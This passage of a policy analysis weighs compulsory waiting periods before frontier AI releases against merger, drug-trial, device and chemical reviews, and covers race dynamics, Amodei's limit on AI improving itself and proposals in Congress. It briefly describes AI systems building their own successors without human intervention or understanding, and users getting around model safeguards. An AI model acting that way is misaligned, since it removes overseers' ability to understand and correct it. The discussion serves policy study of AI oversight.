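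| Medical devices | A comparison with a device already on sale | 90 days | The company must wait | Few refusals, many requests for more data | Four to five months on average |
| New chemicals | The chemical's identity, uses, volume and known hazards | 90 days, or up to 180 with an extension | The company must wait | Restrictions or a ban in 45% of completed reviews (2016–2025) | Over 90 days in more than nine out of ten cases (2017–2022) |

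### Mergers

Before 1976, companies often completed a merger before the government had time to examine it. Even when officials could show that the merger was illegal, courts often would not undo it. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* gives this as the reason Congress made companies notify the government before merging. An open-weight model release is harder to reverse than a merger, since a court can at least try to split up a company.

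In a merger, the buyer and seller both file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Small deals are exempt, and in 2025 the main threshold was $126.4 million. The buyer pays a fee that rises with the size of the deal, and the filing does not count until the fee is paid, according to a statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile. The companies then wait 30 days before completing the deal, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash directly.

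During that time, officials can end the wait early, let it run out or send a "second request" for more documents. After a second request, the companies can't close the deal until they have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. They can then go ahead unless the government sues. A buyer that wants to avoid a second request can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which gives officials another 30 days.

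Very few deals need the longer review. Companies reported 2,006 deals in the 2025 fiscal year. Officials opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of those they could examine in depth, and issued 41 second requests. They took action against 16 reported deals, some of which the companies then abandoned or restructured. The largest deals were more likely to receive a second request. Officials issued them for four of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion and none of the 61 worth $100 million to $150 million.

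Investigations that involve a second request have commonly lasted around a year, although the law firm Akin (2026) reports that they are getting shorter. The companies spend part of that time gathering the requested documents.

Officials can also change how the system works without changing the 30-day wait. They granted 265 of 911 requests to end the wait early in fiscal 2025, after granting only eight in the previous three years combined. The usefulness of the wait also depends on the information companies file at the start. In February 2025 officials introduced a longer form so that they could spot problem deals within the first 30 days. A federal court struck it down a year later. The agencies are appealing, and say the previous form, which is nearly 50 years old, doesn't give them enough information about modern mergers.

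### First human trials of a drug

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold" or lets the trial start sooner. Nobody may give the drug to a volunteer until the application takes effect, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*.

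The company can start the trial if the agency raises no objection during the initial 30-day review. If officials find a problem, the company has to answer their concerns and wait for the agency's permission. The agency aims to reply within 30 days, but the trial can't start without that permission even if the reply is late. If the company sends important new material during the initial review, reviewers can examine it in the time left or start a new 30-day period.

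The FDA can also stop a trial that has already started. It explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that reviewers have little time to decide and that a trial may change significantly after it starts.

It is harder to say how often the agency blocks a first trial. Bioprocess Online (2023) reports an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 a year between 2001 and 2016. The FDA's drug centre received 1,960 new applications in 2025, according to *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. The share of first trials blocked must be much lower than the roughly one-third obtained by dividing 664 by 1,960, because many holds affect trials already under way.

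A short deadline can also push officials' questions to the last minute. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told the trade publication Pink Sheet that the agency may begin rounds of questions on day 29. He said that by the time the company has answered them, it has produced something like a small version of a full drug application (*Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*).

The 30-day wait is a small part of the time a company needs to start a trial. According to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), companies that ask the FDA for a meeting before they file take an average of 380 days to get from that request to the application. After the application takes effect, ethics approval and contracts can take up to another 13 months. For a company that takes the average time before filing and the full 13 months afterwards, the 30-day wait is less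 than 4% of the total.

The department blames much of the early delay on the FDA's failure to make clear what a first trial requires, which leads companies to run unnecessary studies. It also warns that early trials are moving to China and Australia. Opponents of AI reviews similarly argue that the United States could lose its lead because of them. But the department describes the 30-day period as comparable to those in China and Australia and attributes the delay to other causes. The drug example therefore gives little reason to think that a 30-day wait alone drives companies abroad.

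### Medical devices cleared by comparison

A company can bring many medical devices to market by showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. Section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the company to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the device. The company can't start selling until the FDA issues an order agreeing that the two devices are equivalent.

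The FDA first spends up to 15 days checking that the file is complete. It then aims to decide nearly all cases within 90 days, counting only the days when it has the file. If reviewers ask for more information, the clock stops and the company has up to 180 days to answer. A review could last 270 calendar days without the FDA missing its target. The pause is fair because reviewers can't assess data they don't have, but it makes the 90-day target a poor guide to when a product will reach the market.

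Fees from device makers pay for many of the FDA's reviewers. The agency renegotiates them with the industry every five years and accepts performance targets in return, so companies that want faster decisions can pay for more staff.

Comparing a new product with an existing one saves time because reviewers can concentrate on the differences. For AI, reviewers would assess how much danger a new model adds beyond what is already available. Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison in June, when it showed that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

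The approach's weakness is that small differences add up. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last and officials accepted each as roughly equivalent to its predecessor, the danger would more than double after eight releases. Officials would also need to compare each model with a fixed standard.

### New chemicals and the cost of too few reviewers

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to drop about 80% of the new chemical notices companies filed from further review and allow those chemicals onto the market without a formal decision. In 2016 Congress required it to decide on the risk of every new chemical. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, this increased the workload about fivefold.

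The deadline stayed at 90 days, but the EPA typically met it less than 10% of the time from 2017 to 2022, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The actual delays are slightly longer than this implies, because the 90 days begin only after staff have checked that the notice is complete. The law lets the EPA take up to 90 more days, and the agency often gets the company's permission to go beyond that, Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports. Companies presumably agree because the EPA may otherwise make a hurried decision against them.

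A simple estimate shows how long a queue like this takes to clear:

waiting time = cases pending / cases completed per year

On April 1, 2025, the EPA had 427 notices pending. It completed 216 in fiscal 2024, which implies a wait of about two years, but only 72 in the first half of fiscal 2025, which implies about three. Companies were responsible for some of the delay, since 136 of the 427 cases were waiting for them to send information or sign an order. Companies also send new data after the first assessment. In the six months to March 2025, staff completed 178 initial risk assessments and revised or added to 80.

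The backlog has barely changed since. Including applications for exemptions, it was 571 on June 1, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), compared with 564 in the EPA's count 14 months earlier. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 pending chemicals on May 28, of which 416 had waited more than 90 days and 307 more than a year. The council represents chemical companies and wants faster reviews, but the EPA's own figures also show a long queue.

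Auditors have linked the missed deadlines to poor workforce planning. GAO found in 2025 that the responsible division had drafted a strategic plan without identifying the resources it would need for each goal. Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed had faced delays, and some said the delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. A slow review can therefore keep an older and possibly more harmful product in use.

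The EPA's faster review track for low-risk chemicals also developed a backlog. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption, which the EPA is supposed to review within 30 days. An official told Bloomberg Law that the backlog built up because the agency had stopped treating these applications differently from full ones. The EPA has since changed its procedures, but Beveridge & Diamond reported in mid-2026 that it was still missing the 30-day limit.

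The reviews affect what reaches the market. Of the 2,267 notices the EPA finished reviewing between June 2016 and April 2025, it allowed 34% without restrictions and 44% with them. Companies withdrew another 21%. The EPA issued orders barring only 23 chemicals, at least until the company supplied more data, and a court later overturned nine of those orders. Officials can impose restrictions when they lack the evidence to approve or refuse a chemical outright.

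Fees were supposed to help pay for the work, but the EPA's power to charge them was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress extended it only until December 11 and postponed wider reform as the midterm elections approached. The law also requires the EPA to refund a company's fee if the agency misses the deadline without an agreed extension. The refund is meant to encourage speed, but it would take money from an office that is late because it has too few staff.

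AI testers could run into the same problem with far fewer cases. Suppose an office can review two models a month and developers submit three. After a year, 12 models would be waiting, and a new one would wait six months. If silence counted as permission, those 12 models would have come out on time without a finished review. The default therefore determines whether a staff shortage delays companies or weakens the protection the review is supposed to give the public.

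### "Just like an FDA drug"

White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox Business on May 6, 2026, that the administration was studying an order to give developers a clear process for future models. Companies would release them after "they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", he said, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). It was unclear whether he meant testing would be compulsory.

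Hassett compared AI models to finished drugs, which go through years of trials before the FDA decides whether companies can sell them. The 30-day review comes at the start of those trials, when a company wants to give the drug to a small number of people. A limited release to trusted partners is more like that stage. His comparison therefore made the proposal sound stricter than the voluntary window Trump signed four weeks later.

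The White House soon distanced itself from the remark. Chief of staff Susie Wiles responded that Trump would empower innovators instead of bureaucracy. After Trump signed the order on June 2, David Sacks said it was not an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that drug approval is a bad model because delay can kill. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it was available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The newsletter cites estimates that such delays to this class of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when people die waiting for one, so they have reason to be too cautious. This is a good argument against treating a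 government's silence as refusal.

The newsletter also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months a model stays in use. This comparison is less convincing because the drug figure includes the company's own research and trials as well as the government's review. A 30-day wait would matter, since it equals 7% to 10% of the model's time in use, but it is far shorter than a decade.

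The newsletter's stronger argument is that general-purpose tools are harder to review than drugs. Reviewers can check whether a drug treats a particular disease safely, but a model has too many uses for anyone to test them all. Limiting the review to a few severe dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, would avoid some of this difficulty. The newsletter also warns that approval requirements favour big companies with lawyers, and that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional.

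Other critics think the White House's approach has too little in common with the FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the FDA is a civilian agency with public rules, and that companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft order it discusses gave much of the testing to the NSA, which works in secret. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that June's improvised process may have been worse because it lacked the published reasons and chances to appeal that a formal system would require.

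Görgen and Londoño are right about the rules, but agencies with public rules also keep a lot secret. The FDA does not normally reveal that a company has filed for a first human trial, and merger filings are confidential by law. The public can still read the procedures and see how many cases officials handled and the outcomes of those cases. De Mooy proposed similar disclosure for the White House's AI reviews.

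### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is who does the testing. FDA reviewers mostly read the results of studies that the company has already run, and merger officials begin with documents from the two businesses. Thirty days may be enough to review this material. CAISI and AISI run their own experiments on a model, which can take weeks even if none has to be repeated. Copying the 30-day period from drug trials would give AI testers the same time to do much more work.

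Drug companies also know roughly which studies to run, even if the health department thinks the FDA should explain this better. AI testers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. Two competent teams can reach different conclusions because they used different tools or amounts of computing power. Until testers agree on standard tests, a developer can't submit a complete file the way a drug company can.

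Regulators in other fields also face uncertainty. Companies generally don't have to run new toxicity tests before notifying the EPA of a new chemical, so EPA staff often estimate its hazards from data on similar substances. The agency can then restrict the chemical until the company provides better data. AI officials could respond similarly, for example by asking a developer to keep a hosted model's filters strict until testing is finished.

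Models also change after release, as developers update them and users find new ways around their safeguards. Drug trials change too, which is why the FDA can stop one at any time. Device makers normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety, but since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for certain changes in advance. A similar plan could let an AI developer make routine updates without a new review each time. Neither a power to stop a release nor a plan approved in advance would work for an open-weight model.

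The agencies' legal powers are harder to copy because Congress would have to grant them. Companies that break the merger rules face fines of up to $53,088 a day, while a developer that skips the voluntary AI review breaks no law. Even the merger fine would do little to deter a large AI developer, which would owe at most about $1.6 million for releasing a model 30 days early. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and the fine would be about 0.3% of that amount.

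### What a 30-day AI review could borrow

The most useful rule to borrow is that the clock starts only when the file is complete. For an AI review, the file could include:

- a near-final version of the model and one without safeguards
- the developer's own test results, with enough detail to repeat them
- the planned release dates for partners and the public
- a statement of whether the developer will publish the weights

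Officials would need a short deadline for checking the file, or they could delay a release by repeatedly calling the file incomplete. For example, they could have three days to check the file and until day 15 to send their first questions. That would leave the developer two weeks to answer and prevent the surprise on day 29 that Scheineson describes.

Merger review's short first stage, with a longer second stage for hard cases, would also work well for AI models. If officials reviewed 24 models a year and extended reviews as often as they do for all mergers, they would extend about one every two years. But frontier models are probably more like the largest mergers. At the rate for deals over $10 billion, officials would extend about five reviews a year. That rate comes from only 19 deals, but it suggests that a small office could handle the work if most reviews ended on time.

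The drug-trial default seems to fit hosted models best. The developer could release the model after 30 days of silence, but a written objection naming a specific danger would stop the release until officials were satisfied. If officials missed a danger, they could still act after release, as the FDA can with a trial already under way. The case for treating silence as permission is weaker for open-weight models, because officials could not withdraw the model after its release.

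Partner releases could have a faster track, like the one for small quantities of a chemical, but it would need its own staff so that those releases didn't wait in the same queue as the others. Developers' fees could pay for reviewers if the money were reliable and Congress didn't have to renew it every few months. Outside experts could also do some of the reviews. The health department is planning a network of research institutions to help companies prepare and check applications for first trials, and the FDA took applications for a pilot until October 30. Private AI testers could do similar work, as long as developers couldn't choose the testers most likely to approve their models.

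## Compulsory waiting periods as a brake on release races

Merger and drug-trial rules hold every applicant to the same procedure, so a company can't beat a rival to market by ignoring the wait. Besides giving officials time, an equal wait for AI models might therefore remove one of a developer's reasons for cutting its own tests short, which is the wish to release first.

### How racing reduces safety

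In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman created a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much it minds losing.

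Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs *ε* times the 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

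The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, meaning that the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as the difference between total safety and no safety.

| Teams | How much they mind losing (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
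| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts, but the pattern is informative. More teams and fiercer rivalry both raise the risk. So does information about rivals' progress, because a leader that knows its exact lead takes only as many precautions as that lead allows. This is a reason, besides protecting trade secrets, to keep notifications confidential. If a public notice said that a model was 30 days from release, competitors could work out how much testing they need to cut to beat it.

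The model probably overstates the pressure on any single AI release. It has one winner who takes everything, whereas real developers release several models a year and the runner-up still gets customers.

### What an equal wait changes

Suppose developer A finishes training a model on day 0 and developer B finishes a similar one on day 10. Each has 25 days of useful tests to run.

| Situation | A releases | B releases |
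|---|---|---|
| No wait, both test fully | Day 25 | Day 35 |
| No wait, B cuts its tests to 10 days | Day 25 | Day 20 |
| No wait, A cuts its tests to 9 days | Day 9 | Day 10 at the earliest |
| 30-day wait, however much either tests | Day 30 | Day 40 |

Without a wait, A can be sure of releasing first only if it stops testing by day 9, because B could release on day 10 with no tests. A loses 16 days of testing even though it was ahead from the start. With a 30-day wait that begins when each developer submits its finished model, neither can release sooner by skipping tests, so both may as well run all of them.

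Developers that run tests longer than the waiting period would still be at a disadvantage. If the useful tests took 45 days, A would release on day 45, while B could stop testing after 30 days and release on day 40. The four weeks that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations would fit within the wait, but the eight-week laboratory trial of novices would not.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a short wait could delay every release without making any of them safer. Two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster, and know nothing about anyone's capability, each choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. If a wait let them take precautions up to 0.7 without falling behind, both would choose 0.7, and the risk would fall to 30%. A wait that covered precautions only up to 0.4 would not affect their choices, because both teams already do more than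 that.

Developers also have reasons unrelated to rivals for skipping tests. Testing takes staff and computing power, and a bad result may force a delay. A compulsory waiting period keeps testing from putting a developer behind its rivals, but someone still has to run the tests or require them.

A waiting period could also shift the rush to an earlier stage. If the period starts when a developer submits a model, developers will race to submit, perhaps by spending less time filtering training data or teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. If it starts before the model is nearly final, they can let most of it pass before they begin serious testing.

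### Signs of a race in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, GPT-6 Astra 56 days later on September 3, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that on November 17. Competitors kept a similar pace. GPT-5.6 came 30 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, and news of Mythos 5.1 came six days after Astra's release.

A 30-day wait would fit between such releases, but a 90-day wait would not. If the 90 days had started when OpenAI actually released each model, GPT-5.6 would have reached the public on October 7, more than a month after Astra was ready, and customers would always have been buying a model that its developer had already surpassed.

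In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. This is more direct evidence of shortened testing than frequent releases, which don't prove that anyone cut tests. Few testing periods since then are on public record, and most of those were also a week or less, although SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release.

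Company rules have also allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival moves first. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that any such change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and would acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause that year. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk once a comparable model is available, but if every developer follows this reasoning, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

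According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily, for example by pausing general releases of new frontier models in November. Competition evidently doesn't rule out caution, although a company can be more cautious when it is ahead.

### A rival outside the rule

An equal wait preserves the order of release only among developers that have to observe it. Against anyone else, a developer's lead shrinks by the length of the wait:

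remaining lead = original lead − wait

If a developer is 60 days ahead of a rival that the rule doesn't cover, a 30-day wait cuts its lead to 30 days, and a 90-day wait puts it 30 days behind. A developer that falls behind has to choose between obeying the rule and keeping its customers, so it has a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

| Original lead over the uncovered rival | After a 30-day wait | After a 90-day wait |
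|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days ahead | 30 days behind |
| 143 days (Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3) | 113 days ahead | 53 days ahead |
| 183 days (about six months) | 153 days ahead | 93 days ahead |

Parekh summarises Amodei as saying that American developers are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. If so, a 90-day wait would use up at most about half of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, but it could easily change which of two American developers releases first. Covering every American frontier developer therefore matters more to the order of release than covering China does.

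The subtraction also makes the leak look somewhat worse than it is. A Chinese developer that distils an American hosted model can't start until that model is available, so the wait delays both developers. A developer that has to hold back a release still has the model, and its own government can use it in the meantime, so falling behind in release dates is more a commercial loss than a loss of technological leadership.

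Repeated waits don't add up if the developer keeps training new models in the meantime. Each release arrives 30 or 90 days later than it otherwise would. The delays can add up if the law stops a developer from using one model to help build the next.

### Amodei's wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei (2026) proposed a compulsory waiting period on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider principle of pacing the frontier.

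The waiting period is part of the speed limit. Under the proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable new model to help improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

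The proposal restricts internal use and does not set a waiting period for release. If the 60 to 90 days had started on February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely, they would have ended between April 25 and May 25. Glasswing partners got the model on April 7, so they could have used it for 18 to 48 days before Anthropic's researchers could use it to build a successor.

A separate part of Amodei's plan would let the government use a well-defined administrative process to block any release, internal training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. If they had to send these assessments to officials promptly, the government would learn about a model's dangers weeks or months before release, much earlier than the EU's Code of Practice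 guarantees.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue, according to Parekh. This line may be hard to draw, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher.

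The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 it recommends for everyone is good evidence of a race. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the shorter period an experiment and may lengthen it. If a developer that thinks 60 days is wise will accept only 14 on its own, a common rule could get all developers to accept more.

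Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days.

The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates these median effects:

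| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

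Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Under the same modelling by Lifland, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

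Anthropic's position on blocking releases has been less consistent than these essays suggest. In June Amodei wanted the government to block or reverse releases that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Six weeks later Amodei was again asking for a power to block releases.

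### OpenAI's deadline for the government

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has the expertise and staff to do it. OpenAI published the proposal on June 2, the day Trump signed the voluntary 30-day review.

CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. CAISI would have to finish within a "defined statutory timeline". If it was late, the developer could release the model without penalty.

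The blueprint therefore amounts to a waiting period that ends when CAISI finishes or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. But OpenAI doesn't specify the most important detail, which is how many days CAISI should get. In 14 days, testers could do little beyond running existing tests, while a 90-day wait would be longer than the recent gaps between OpenAI's releases.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. There are also no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the risks. But if the law made every developer wait until the deadline, they would all wait equally long even if CAISI hadn't finished an evaluation. The blueprint instead lets a developer go ahead as soon as CAISI finishes, so a company whose review was quick could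 overtake one whose review was slow. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but it would also delay models that testers had already found harmless.

The blueprint also applies only to public release. Developers could still share a model with testing partners beforehand, and a new version would need another evaluation only if it crossed some threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that governments may not learn enough from tests triggered by release, and proposes periodic outside assessments that would also cover highly capable models used internally.

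OpenAI wants a federal framework to override state rules on the same risks. Khan's more urgent warning is that if Congress cancelled those rules before CAISI was ready, developers would for a time face neither state nor federal rules. Unlike OpenAI, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

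### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as of December 4. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
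| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Revised version of an earlier bill | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

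The MONITOR Act would require approval, so its effect on a race would depend on how quickly the regulator decides and what happens if it is late. Without a firm deadline, two developers that submitted similar models on the same day could get answers months apart for reasons unrelated to safety, and the regulator would then be deciding the order of release. The new-chemicals programme shows how easily such a queue can form. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A published law would at least give a company in OpenAI's position last June written rules to rely on.

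The FRONTIER Act began as a joint bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, numbered H.R. 9925 according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). A power to block releases slows racing less than an approval requirement does, because a developer can go ahead unless officials object in time. Such a power would remove the gain from skipping tests only if the law also set a period during which nobody could release.

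The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's idea of pacing, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Amodei thinks AI may be able to build its successors without people "in the near future", but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

None of the three is likely to pass soon. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will then have to reintroduce any that haven't passed. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has been received coolly outside Anthropic. The White House can act faster than Congress on some of these issues. Its SI Force has given frontier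 developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, though this doesn't require them to delay releases.

### Whether a wait protects the leaders

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company proposing a slowdown is the one currently winning the race. A wait of equal length for every company favours whoever is ahead, because it preserves the order of release. It is also harder on small companies. A start-up with a year's worth of cash would spend a quarter of it during a 90-day wait, while an established developer could rely on revenue from its older models.

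Khan similarly argues that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's blueprint would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The effect would depend on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays. Few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so a high threshold would spare most of them.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors usually means less risk, so a rule that keeps newcomers out could make the race safer even as it harms competition. That is a poor reason to protect particular companies, but helping more companies reach the frontier would usually increase risk.

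Amodei relies partly on competition to raise standards. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in. He also argues that Anthropic, by racing, encourages others to race. Recruitment pressure probably works best for inexpensive practices. A rival would have to lose many applicants before a 90-day wait was worth the lost revenue.

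### China and the length of the slowdown

Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. He also wants tighter export controls, which would slow China while American developers wait.

Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, and he thinks the United States' lead of months is far too short for that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

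They disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. If a few extra weeks of testing per model are enough, the downsides of an American rule are tolerable and China is a manageable problem. If the work takes years, no domestic waiting period, whether 30 or 90 days, would be long enough.

### Defenders who have to wait too

A waiting period can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a 90-day rule had covered the partner release of Mythos Preview, Glasswing's members would have received the model on July 6 instead of April 7, leaving them 53 days before GLM-5.3 appeared instead of 143. On the earlier repair estimate, with half of the remaining systems fixed every 43 days, about 60% would still have been exposed when GLM-5.3 came out, compared with 14% without the wait.

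The wait could apply only to public release, with defenders given access as partners in the meantime. Small organisations outside the partner group would still have to wait, and would need the partners' fixes quickly. Developers would also have a reason to call ordinary customers "partners" so that they could start selling early. A rule would therefore need to limit who counts as a partner and what partners may use the model for.

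### More reasons to keep models in-house

A compulsory wait before release makes internal use of a model more attractive. For 30 or 90 days, the developer has a model that competitors can't buy or copy, and its own researchers can use it to build the next one. A rule meant to slow the race could therefore speed up internal development, which outsiders can't see.

Amodei's wait is aimed at this problem, but on its own it encourages earlier release, because a developer that can't use its best model for research has less reason to delay selling it. If both waits applied to the same model, developers would gain less by moving it between internal and commercial use.

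The two waits would need very different enforcement, because anyone can see a public release but only someone inside the company can see which model its researchers used to design an experiment. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have roughly the same access as employees, and could check computing logs and talk to research staff. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Unless every frontier developer had them, a company that obeyed the internal wait could not tell whether its rivals did too, and would again have a reason to cheat.
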